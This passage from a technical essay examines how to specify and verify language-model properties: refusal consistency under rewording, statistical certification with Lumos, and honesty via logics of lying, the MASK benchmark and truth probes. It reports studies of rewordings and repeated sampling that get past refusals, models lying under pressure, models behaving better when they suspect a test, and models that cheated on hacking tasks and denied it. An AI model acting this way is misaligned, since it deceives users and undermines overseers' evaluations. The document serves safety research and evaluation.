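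Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation of the regulations. DeepSeek-V3 found 78% of the violations by itself and 94% together with RvLLM. The combined method reports a violation if either part finds one, so adding RvLLM could not lower this rate, but it could add false alarms. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding RvLLM raised the share of lawful scenarios wrongly reported as violations from zero to 17%, although the test included only 24 lawful scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mistakes in evaluating the predicates. In this test, the model being tested also evaluated the predicates.

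An experiment on school algebra shows how much the results depend on which model evaluates the predicates. The software checked 23 wrong solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B against rules for solving inequalities. With the same rules, it found errors in 52% of the solutions when DeepSeek-V3 evaluated the predicates and in 22% when Qwen 2.5 32B did. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the result would still depend on how they interpret the text.

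### The regress argument

All three methods face the same objection, which applies equally to judge models that label refusals and probes that look for lies. For the stop sign, it runs as follows:

1. The property that people want contains a concept with no formal definition, "stop sign".
2. The formula uses the detector g instead, so a proof establishes only a claim about g.
3. The claim about stop signs follows only if g accepts every image of a stop sign.
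4. That condition contains the concept "stop sign" again, so nobody can state it formally without another stand-in predicate.
5. The new predicate needs the same justification, and so does every later one.

The conclusion is that no series of proofs can establish the original property. Two statements would be enough to do so:

∀x: x shows a stop sign ⇒ g(x) = yes
∀x: g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

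Together they imply that the car decelerates at every stop sign, but a verifier can prove only the lower one.

The argument is sound, but it only rules out establishing the property by proof alone. People can support the upper statement with tests, as they do for other assumptions in engineering. For example, the proof that the car stays on the road assumes that the car's sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, a figure that someone has to measure because no theorem establishes it.

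Xie and colleagues' suggestions for obtaining specification networks support this reply. Developers can train a detector for a single narrow task, using different data, and preferably a different design, from the network being verified. Researchers and companies can share detectors in public repositories, and regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV can supply reference versions.

Suppose the detector g misses 20 of 10,000 test photographs of stop signs, and a verifier proves that the network f decelerates whenever g accepts. Then f can fail on at most those 20 photographs. Statistical certification can turn this 0.2% into a bound on f's failure rate for new photographs from the same source. But the developers could also have run f on the 10,000 photographs and found a failure rate no higher than 0.2% without any proof. Using g saves work when many networks share it or when developers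 often retrain f, because each new network or version needs a new proof but no new photographs. The bound does not hold against an attacker who looks for signs that g misses.

The reply also requires g to make its mistakes independently of f. If both networks learned from photographs of clean signs, both may miss a faded one, and the car would drive past it even though the proof succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the railway regulations, the same model answered the question and evaluated the predicates, so a misunderstanding could affect both the answer and the evaluation.

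The stand-in predicate should be simpler than the network to be verified, but for sentences it is often more complicated. The smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the classifier they verified, and no proof covers the encoder.

Where the predicate appears in the formula determines which mistakes matter. In the stop-sign property, it is part of the condition for braking. If g accepts an image without a stop sign, the verifier may report a harmless counterexample, but if g misses a real sign, the guarantee doesn't cover that image. In a requirement such as "the reply is truthful", the predicate applies to the output, so the dangerous mistake is accepting an untruthful reply. Casadio and colleagues verify only the boxes for questions that need special treatment. If an ordinary question falls into such a box, the chatbot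 unnecessarily discloses that it is a machine. If the boxes instead marked requests as safe to answer, a box that included too much could let a dangerous request through.

Testing a predicate also requires people who agree on the right answers. People will rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a stop sign, but Casadio and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed about which altered sentences should keep their original label. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Someone would have to decide what counts as a question about being a robot before more test sentences could resolve such disagreements.

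## Refusal consistency

A chatbot that refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another annoys honest users and shows dishonest ones how to get an answer. Developers would therefore like a model M to meet this condition:

∀x, x′: same(x, x′) ⇒ (refuses(M(x)) ⇔ refuses(M(x′)))

Here x and x′ are prompts, and the double arrow means "exactly when". If x and x′ are requests for the same thing, the model must refuse both or neither. A violation consists of two conversations, so the condition is a hyperproperty, like monotonicity. The condition doesn't specify which requests the model should refuse, so a model can satisfy it by refusing everything or by answering everything.

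Checking the formula requires a relation for "same", a predicate for "refuses" and a mathematical description of how M produces text.

### What counts as the same request

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, define a violation as an accepted prompt and a rejected prompt whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which is close to how a query to a verifier would be written. An encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers reworded 2,000 prompts from public benchmarks and kept a rewording only if its cosine with the original was at least 0.60. This produced about 10,000 prompts, all meant to be harmless.

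Two of the models they tested, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, refused the same share of these prompts, 4.7%. For each refusal, the researchers took the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and scored how differently the model processed them from the refused prompt, token by token. The average score passed a fixed threshold for 41% of Mistral's refusals but only 0.4% of Qwen's. Models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how they process refused and accepted prompts. The score measures how far apart two prompts are in the model's internal values, not how often the formula fails.

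In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two GPT-4-series models refused harmful requests more than 94% of the time over 3,200 runs with slightly altered prompts. Even so, about a third of the prompts they normally refused had at least one variant they didn't refuse. The models often switched between refusing and complying on requests for ransomware notes, but never on requests for executable malware.

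It isn't always clear whether two prompts make the same request. For example, two prompts might both ask a model to judge how offensive a text is, but only one might require an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when the prompt didn't require an answer, and models generally refused less when it did.

### What counts as a refusal

Researchers often detect refusals by searching for fixed phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, such as "i'm sorry", "i can't" or "advise against". This predicate is completely formal, but it only approximates refusal. It wrongly includes "I can't recommend this book highly enough" and misses "That is not something I will help with".

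The alternative is to use judge models, as Larsen (2025) did in *The Instability of Safety* to sort replies into refusals, full answers, and partial answers with caveats. Two judges with the same instructions agreed on 89.1% of replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts got different verdicts in different runs according to one judge's labels, and 27% according to the other's.

Losing a refusal also doesn't always produce a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced words in harmful requests that Qwen3.5 models had refused. The substitutions removed 20% of the 2-billion-parameter model's refusals and 8% of the 27-billion-parameter model's, but the share of replies that a separate judge rated harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points. Most of the changed replies violated the consistency formula without giving the user anything dangerous.

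### Same prompt, different verdict

Software can choose each token from the network's scores in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens.

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes these changes partly to rounding on graphics processors and partly to the judge, which sometimes changed its verdict.

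If M is a function, the consistency formula is always true when x and x′ are the same prompt. But these systems sometimes refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another, and a specification that treats M as a function can't express that inconsistency.

### The formula in VNN-LIB 2.0

With greedy decoding and no rounding, M is a function, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can compare two of its runs. Suppose the prompt fills 20 positions, the reply fills the next 40, and the network returns a score for every possible next token after each position. In the usual design, these scores depend only on the tokens so far, so one run on the prompt and reply together covers every step of generation. The verifier can search for both at once, as long as the query forces each token of the reply to be the one that greedy decoding would pick. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, numbered 0 to 2, the query might begin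 like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X int64 [60])
  (declare-output Y float32 [60,3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 int64 [60])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [60,3]))

(assert (or
  (and (== X[20] 0) (>= Y[19,0] Y[19,1]) (>= Y[19,0] Y[19,2]))
  (and (== X[20] 1) (>= Y[19,1] Y[19,0]) (>= Y[19,1] Y[19,2]))
  (and (== X[20] 2) (>= Y[19,2] Y[19,0]) (>= Y[19,2] Y[19,1]))))
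```

The assertion covers only the first token of the first reply. Each of its last three lines compares one candidate's score with those of all the others. A specification writer would rather write Y[19,X[20]], meaning "the score of whichever token is at position 20", but the grammar of Roy and colleagues allows only constants as positions.

Three tokens require 3 × 2 = 6 score comparisons. A realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 50,000 × 49,999, or about 2.5 billion, for every generated token. Written out, the comparisons for one generated token take up more than 50 gigabytes of text. Two replies of 40 tokens each require 200 billion comparisons in total.

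The author can make the query much shorter by declaring an extra network whose single input, m, serves as a free variable. The query then requires m to be at least as large as every score and equal to the score of the chosen token, which takes about 150,000 comparisons per token. The author could also add an operation to the ONNX file that finds the highest score, with the usual drawback that the verifier then checks an edited network.

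The fixed lengths are harder to avoid. A tensor's shape consists of constants, and both copies must have the same shape, so every prompt has 20 positions and every reply 40, with padding for shorter ones. A proof for these lengths doesn't apply to longer prompts, and the query can't detect a refusal that starts at the 41st token.

VNN-LIB treats a model as a function, so it cannot express sampling. In principle, an author could write out the probability of a refusal as a sum over all possible replies, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸ replies of 40 tokens. Asking only whether a refusal is possible doesn't help either. Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every reply some probability, so both a refusal and an answer are possible for every prompt.

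A query can express "same" by declaring the encoder as another network and comparing its output vectors by cosine, which is a sum of products if the vectors have length 1. The greedy version is therefore definable but unsupported. An author can write it with stand-ins for "same" and "refuses", but few verifiers accept products of variables, and none in the 2026 competition worked on a network anywhere near the size of a current chatbot. A better verifier would still leave the regress problem, because its proof would be about similarity as the encoder measures it.

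### From a harmless request to a harmful one

If such a verifier existed and could check every pair of prompts that an encoder rates as similar, any model that passed would be useless. For example, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph of seven questions in which lines connect questions with similar meanings. One question asks for ways to acquire illegal drugs without getting caught. It is connected to a question about how people avoid police surveillance, which is connected to a question about the most secure messaging apps.

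The lines connect all seven questions, so a model that gives the same verdict across every line must refuse all of them or none. It therefore either helps people buy illegal drugs or refuses to recommend a messaging app.

The argument works for any relation. If x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is a chain of prompts in which each counts as the same request as the next, consistency gives

refuses(M(x₀)) ⇔ refuses(M(x₁)) ⇔ … ⇔ refuses(M(xₙ))

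If x₀ is harmless and xₙ is harmful, the model is wrong about one of them. The same reasoning ruled out global robustness for every useful image classifier. A cosine of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so two steps can turn a vector by about 106 degrees, which is more than a right angle.

Part of the trouble comes from using similarity in place of sameness. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, but A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. People's judgements have this problem too, because a series of changes that each seem too small to matter can add up to a different request.

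### Restricting the relation

One remedy is to sort prompts into separate groups, each containing rewordings of one request, and to require consistency only within a group, so that no chain can leave its group. If the groups are finite lists, a tester can run the model on every entry (with greedy decoding) instead of using a verifier, but the result doesn't cover wordings that aren't on the list. Regions of vectors, such as the boxes that Casadio and colleagues drew around paraphrases, cover more, but regions with different correct verdicts must not overlap.

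Another remedy is to exempt borderline requests. Suppose a judge model gives every prompt a risk score from 0 to 1, and the formula applies only if both prompts score below 0.3 or both score above 0.7. A chain of prompts from harmless to harmful then has a gap in which the model may change its verdict. But anyone who trusts the score this far can require the model to answer below 0.3 and refuse above 0.7, which guarantees consistency in those ranges. Consistency is most useful between those limits, where nobody has settled the right verdict. Anonto and colleagues kept only prompts with risk scores from 0.30 to 0.70. If the exemption instead depends on the model's own confidence, as in confidence-based robustness, a model that is never confident always passes.

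An author could also let the verdict change gradually, so that one rewording changes the probability of a refusal by at most 5 percentage points. Going from 1% to 99% would then take at least 20 steps, but the chain in the seven questions has only two. For a model to treat both ends correctly, the limit would have to be 49 points, which would hardly restrict anything.

The most practical restriction is to allow some pairs to receive different verdicts but limit how many. A model has to change its verdict somewhere, but perhaps few of the pairs that users actually write fall on opposite sides of that boundary. This version of the property is about a share of inputs, which first-order languages like those discussed earlier can't express in general. Lumos was designed for such claims.

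### Lumos

Lumos, published in December 2025, is a programming language for stating how often a language model behaves well on prompts from a chosen distribution. A Lumos program describes how to generate one random test and how to mark the result. The Lumos software runs the program many times and calculates a range for the true success rate. It uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on models available only through an online interface.

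The prompts come from a graph. Its nodes hold pieces of text, such as questions or the names of drugs, and its edges connect related ones. Refusal consistency might look like this in Lumos:

```
G := getGraph("paraphrases.csv")
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson" :
  a := sample(meas(G.N))
  b := sample(meas(NB(a)))
  r1 := L(a.L[0])
  r2 := L(b.L[0])
toEstimate(refuses(r1) = refuses(r2))
```

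Each node holds a prompt, and each edge connects two wordings of the same request. The program picks a random prompt `a` and then a random neighbour `b`, with probabilities set by the author-supplied function `meas`. `L` sends a prompt to the model, and `refuses` is an external judge that returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The last line records whether the two verdicts match. The `estimateProb` line sets the number of runs to 1,000 and the chance of error to 5%.

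Chaudhary and colleagues don't test refusal consistency. In their closest example, a model receives two prompts that differ only in an engineer's gender, and a judge decides whether the replies agree in meaning.

The program can handle the features that VNN-LIB could not. Prompts and replies can have any length, and if the software samples tokens at random, the measured rate includes that randomness. If a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time, for example, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. To measure the effect of rewording, an author therefore also needs to run the program with b equal to a.

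### Working out an interval

Suppose that a program runs 50 times and the verdicts match every time. The true rate p could still be below 100%, because 50 successes in a row can be luck. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, takes as its lower bound the value of p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of just 2.5%. Fifty successes in 50 runs have probability p⁵⁰, so

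p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The interval runs from 0.93 to 1. The other 2.5% of the permitted error is allotted to the upper bound. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The calculation requires the runs to be independent and follow the same distribution, so Chaudhary and colleagues do not allow judges and other external tools to remember earlier runs or change during the test. Establishing a lower bound of 99% takes 368 runs without a failure, and 99.99% takes about 37,000.

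### Conversations, e-mail addresses and driving

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of certification to conversations in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, before Lumos existed. Chaudhary and colleagues show how to write the same specifications in Lumos. Wang and colleagues built graphs of questions on chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other illegal acts. They generated conversations by drawing questions independently, following a path of similar questions, or imitating an attacker who retreats to a less harmful question after a refusal and moves closer to the harmful target after an answer. A judge model decided whether any reply revealed the target.

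In conversations designed to cause harm, the lower bound on the probability of such a reply reached 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest of the models tested, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskiest. The researchers measured a probability because they assume that every language model will fail in some conversation, so a yes-or-no property would not distinguish between models.

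The privacy test used ten prompts based on the Enron e-mail collection, each of which asks the model to complete someone's e-mail address. The program made 50 versions of each prompt by adding random instructions in front of it to discourage refusals. A separate tool, Beaver, calculated bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private, over all the replies it could generate. On average, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen3 4B, so Chaudhary and colleagues report at least a 24% chance of a leak.

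The results vary widely between prompts. Three prompts have an upper bound of 0.21, and the other seven have an upper bound of 1, which is compatible with no leaks. The 0.21 is exactly the margin of error that the statistical method adds for 50 identical observations, so Beaver must have computed a probability of privacy of about zero every time for those three prompts. The hostile instructions cannot explain the 24%, because the average upper bound is the same without them. How the software picks tokens also matters a great deal. When judged by one reply per prompt with default settings, the model kept the address private 94% to 99% of the time.

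Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to two models that can read images and asked whether the car had to stop, whether a right turn was possible, and whether a building blocked the route. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn possible? | LLaVA | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
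| Right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Building in the way? | LLaVA | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Building in the way? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns drops sharply in the rain. The road was clear in all of those scenes, so the correct answer was always "yes", and a wrong answer means the car waits when it could turn. In the example Chaudhary and colleagues print, the model's answer advises against turning because of poor visibility. They emphasise this drop and call it a critical safety risk, but LLaVA's answers about stopping in clear weather are more alarming. Those answers are right at most 30% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and in one scene the answer is that there is no need to stop for a barrier straight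 ahead.

### Rare failures, other prompts and judge errors

An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt gets a harmful reply with probability q, the probability of at least one harmful reply in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 1%, that probability reaches 63% after a hundred attempts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses this formula to argue that tests with greedy decoding underestimate risk. An attacker can also look for the prompts with the highest q, which can't be identified from an average over a distribution. A model with a certified consistency rate of 99% may still have a short list of rewordings that always get a harmful reply.

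*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds the worst case over small changes to a conversation's vectors. The simple method multiplies the bounds for each turn, so a 95% guarantee per turn shrinks to 36% after 20 turns. The paper obtains stronger guarantees by dividing conversations into clusters and bounding the risk both within each cluster and in moving between them. But a rewording can move a vector much further than such guarantees allow, so they don't cover all rewordings.

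A statistical bound also applies only to the distribution defined in the program. If the graph of paraphrases contains only polite English sentences, the interval doesn't cover slang, other languages or wordings that become popular later. Changing the graph and rerunning the program is much easier than writing a new test, but someone has to know which wordings to add.

The interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes either. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy and leave better judges to other research. Consistency is especially sensitive to these mistakes because every comparison uses two verdicts. If the judge mislabels 5% of replies at random, a perfectly consistent model would seem to contradict itself in 9.5% of pairs on average (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). More runs would only narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

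## Honesty

A judge can usually recognise a refusal from the reply alone. Lies are harder to recognise, because whether a false sentence is a lie or a mistake depends on what the speaker knows. A formula for honesty therefore has to mention something besides the reply.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that people often confuse. With S standing for any statement, they define them as follows:

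truthful: ∀S: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
honest: ∀S: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Suppose an assistant's only source is an old timetable that lists the last train at 23:10, but the train now leaves at 22:40. If the assistant answers "23:10", it is honest but not truthful. If it answers "22:40" to sell the user an earlier ticket, it is dishonest even though the answer happens to be truthful. A system that never says anything satisfies both formulas, so developers also have to require useful answers.

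The two formulas are missing different parts. Truthfulness needs a predicate that identifies true sentences, and such predicates exist in narrow fields. For a network that should output the sum of two numbers, "true" means y = x₁ + x₂, which is an ordinary linear constraint. A specification covering sentences in general would need a stand-in, such as a fact-checking model. But truth depends only on the sentence and the world, so the specification doesn't have to refer to what the network believes. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems partly for this reason. They also call a system truthful if it *rarely* states falsehoods, a condition on the share of false statements that suits statistical certification.

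A specification of honesty needs a predicate for what the network believes, and arithmetic doesn't have one. Anyone can check that 7 + 6 = 11 is false, but that doesn't show whether the network that wrote it had computed the correct answer, 13.

### Logics of lying

Languages that can express lying already exist. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews definitions in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "agent i believes that". Of the three definitions of lying that Heidenreich examines in detail, only one meets all the criteria that the review takes from philosophy. Sakama and colleagues proposed it in 2010:

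Cᵢⱼ p ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Iᵢ Bⱼ p

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Let i be an estate agent, j a customer and p the claim that the flat has new floors.

- Cᵢⱼ p: the estate agent tells the customer that the floors are new.
- Bᵢ ¬p: the estate agent believes that they are not new.
- Iᵢ Bⱼ p: the estate agent intends the customer to believe that they are new.

The formula doesn't require p to be false or the customer to believe it. If the landlord replaced the floors last week without telling the estate agent, the statement is true but still a lie. The other two definitions are incomplete because one doesn't mention a listener, and in the other the speaker intends only to seem sincere to the listener.

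van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, adds the bluffer, who says p while believing neither p nor its opposite. A bluff breaks the honesty formula of Evans and colleagues but isn't a lie. Readers who compare the two works should know that van Ditmarsch uses "truthful" for a speaker who believes what she says, which Evans and colleagues call honest.

In this kind of logic, an agent believes p if p holds in every situation the agent considers possible. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. Anne considers it possible that Bill has 1 or 3, so she is lying if she says "I know your number". Bill doesn't believe her, because he knows that she has 2 or 4 and could not know his number in either case. If he had heard 1, he would have believed her and wrongly concluded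 that she had 0.

A program can work all this out because the rules of the riddle determine what each player considers possible. A network has no such rules, so an author can write Bᵢ ¬p about a language model, but there is no agreed way to calculate from its weights or replies whether the formula is true.

### The missing rule for beliefs

Evans and colleagues expect a good rule for ascribing beliefs to an AI system to pick out beliefs that predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. They don't propose such a rule.

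A black-box language refers to a network only through its function, so it can't describe the network's internal computations or distinguish two networks with the same function. If one of two such networks can be honest while the other is dishonest, a black-box language can't define honesty.

Here is a candidate pair. Two networks receive the distance x that a used car has travelled, in thousands of kilometres, and output the number y that the buyer sees:

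Network H: n = ReLU(x − 2), y = ReLU(n)
Network L: n = ReLU(x), y = ReLU(n − 2)

For a car that has travelled 50,000 km, both networks output 48. In H, the hidden neuron already contains 48, and the output repeats it. In L, the hidden neuron contains 50, and the output is 2 lower. If the hidden value counts as the network's belief about the distance, H is honest but mistaken because it reports a false belief, whereas L has a true belief and reports something else. Both networks compute max(0, x − 2) for every x, so no formula about the function can distinguish them.

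Nobody thinks an odometer has beliefs, and the example works only because of the supposition about n. Someone could equally say that the belief in H is n + 2, which is 50, and that H is dishonest too. Evans and colleagues intend their second criterion to settle such disputes, but its phrase "corresponds naturally" is too imprecise to do so.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers would reject the example. Evans and colleagues refer to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs when doing so helps predict its behaviour. If there is nothing more to having beliefs than this, H and L have the same beliefs, because they behave identically in every situation. L would never show 50 to anyone, so the hidden 50 doesn't help predict any behaviour. On this view, two networks with the same function can't differ in honesty, and the argument for undefinability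 fails.

Human liars usually do behave differently somewhere, for example by telling a friend what they hide from a customer. We can give the odometer a second input a, which is 0 for a mechanic and 1 for a buyer, and suppose it shows x to mechanics and x − 2 to buyers. If the answer to the mechanic counts as the belief, honesty becomes

∀x: F(x, 1) = F(x, 0)

which is an ordinary formula about the function.

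Treating belief as behaviour therefore lets us define honesty, but only after we decide which situations reveal a belief, and that decision isn't obvious. Suppose a = 1 also means that the manufacturer ran the engine for 2,000 km on a test bench before the car was sold. Subtracting 2 would then be a correction, and both answers would be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that for current language models the evidence may not determine which beliefs and goals a model has. If so, changing the specification language would not solve the problem, because even a formula that can mention every weight needs a definite property to describe.

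The undefinability result thus holds if we count some internal states as beliefs, but not if we define belief by behaviour. Each view has a practical method for measuring honesty.

### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief behaviourally, as its answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that it also answers related questions consistently. The dataset has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each example contains a proposition (such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%"), the correct answer, neutral questions, and a human-written pressure prompt. The pressure prompt might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would benefit from a false claim.

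The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt once and the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions.
2. A judge model extracts the claim that each reply makes about the proposition, if there is one.
3. A program compares the claims. A lie is a claim under pressure that differs from the model's consistent neutral claim.

Let a(M(x)) be the claim that the judge extracts from the reply to prompt x. For a pressure prompt x and a neutral question q, a model with a stable belief passes if

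a(M(x)) = a(M(q)) or a(M(x)) = none

The condition compares runs, so it is a hyperproperty, like refusal consistency. A yes-or-no proposition takes six replies, including repetitions. The condition doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that is wrong about the poverty rate can still pass.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, range from about 42% to 96%. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a social game, reports newer results for 12 models on the public examples. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 48%, among the lower scores. The scores barely predicted which models deceived other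 players successfully (a correlation of −0.16, which could easily be chance).

These percentages depend on several choices in the definition:

- The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and models without a stable belief. Together these account for about 25% to 35% of responses, and Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise a model's score. A model that asserts something under pressure without having any stable belief is bluffing, and the honesty formula of Evans and colleagues would count that against it.
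- In 27% of the private examples, the prompt itself supplies the facts and there is no neutral question. "Belief" there means whatever the prompt told the model.
- Intent to deceive, the last part of the modal definition, comes from the scenario. Ren and colleagues say that they don't check for it separately.
- It matters what counts as a statement. Honesty scores in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* fell when the judge considered only the final response and left out the model's visible reasoning.

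The automatic judge also introduces errors. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that comparing runs detects more than random inconsistency.

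### When neutral questions don't reveal a belief

Smith and colleagues raise two objections to individual MASK examples. A system prompt that gives the model a job and a reason to mislead may amount to an instruction to play a character, and it is unclear whether a false statement made in character is a lie. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case the model contradicts the answer it gave to a neutral prompt but honestly reports its new belief. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that could change beliefs, such as those that claim to present new evidence, and left out obviously fictional scenes. Smith and colleagues still consider one MASK example, in which the prompt supplies the facts, to be ambiguous.

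The other worry is that a model may recognise MASK as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK's prompts as examples of test-like text and contrasts them with real users' conversations. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test could pass MASK and still lie to users. It could also hide a belief by answering the neutral question falsely. If it then gives the same false answer under pressure, the two answers match and MASK counts the reply as honest.

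In practice, a model may not answer direct questions honestly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested on hacking tasks by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Those questions were about the models' own actions, whereas MASK tests models on public facts such as poverty rates, which a model has less reason to hide. But the honest answers developers most want are often about a model's own actions.

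Asking more neutral questions would expose a lying model only if it revealed the lie in one of its answers. A lying model that never does so computes the same function as one that is sincerely mistaken, so any difference between the two could only be found by examining their internals.

### A truth probe as a specification

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a network's hidden values. Researchers run the model on statements known to be true or false and record the vector z that one layer produces. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·z + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which such probes worked best on the middle layers of small models. It concludes that a model can give a wrong answer even when its earlier layers have determined the right one. If the score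 stands in for belief, honesty means the model never gives an answer the probe scores as false.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because it can name hidden values. Suppose that a prompt fills positions 0 to 19 and the model's one-word answer goes into position 20. The vocabulary has three tokens, of which token 0 is "Yes", and the layer produces two numbers per position. The core of the query is:

```
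(declare-network f
  (declare-input X int64 [21])
  (declare-hidden Z float32 [21,2] "layer_16")
  (declare-output Y float32 [21,3]))

(assert (== X[20] 0))
(assert (and (>= Y[19,0] Y[19,1]) (>= Y[19,0] Y[19,2])))
(assert (< (+ (* 0.8 Z[20,0]) (* -0.5 Z[20,1]) 0.1) 0.0))
```

The first two assertions require that the answer is "Yes" and that greedy decoding would choose it. The last assertion requires the probe, with w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0.1, to give a negative score. A complete query would also limit the prompt to valid tokens and fix the positions that contain the question, leaving the text before the question free to vary. A second query would cover the answer "No".

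If the verifier finds no solution, it has proved that no text placed before this question makes the model answer "Yes" while the probe scores that answer as false. The probe's weights are constants, so it adds only one linear constraint, with 8,192 terms for a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B. The query is unsupported in practice because the language model is too large.

The proof is about the score, and by the regress argument no further proof can show that the score matches belief. The odometer example shows how the score and the belief can differ. A researcher who trains a probe on the true distances of well-used cars will find n + 2 for network H and n for network L, and both probes give 50 for the car with 50,000 km. A probe therefore shows what someone can calculate from the hidden values, but not that the network uses this number as its own estimate.

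A probe used for verification also has to work on more inputs than one used to monitor a chatbot, which only needs to work on prompts that people write. A verifier searches every sequence of tokens for one where the model's answer and the probe's score don't match, so it will tend to find the prompts on which the probe is wrong, including gibberish.

Training against such a formula also risks what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the easiest solution may be for the system to believe the falsehood. Training could turn network L into network H this way, so that the hidden value and the output agree but the buyer still sees 48.

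### How well probes generalise

The query covers every text that could precede the question, so it needs a probe that works in every context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The tests used 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the characters. The paper measured each probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that always ranks false answers higher.

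Most of the earlier probes did well when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. But a probe can succeed at this by recognising the prompt, so the researchers also tested the probes with both answers placed after the character's prompt. They separately tested whether probes detect obedience rather than truth. For example, the model had to calculate 7 + 6 and write the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

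| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
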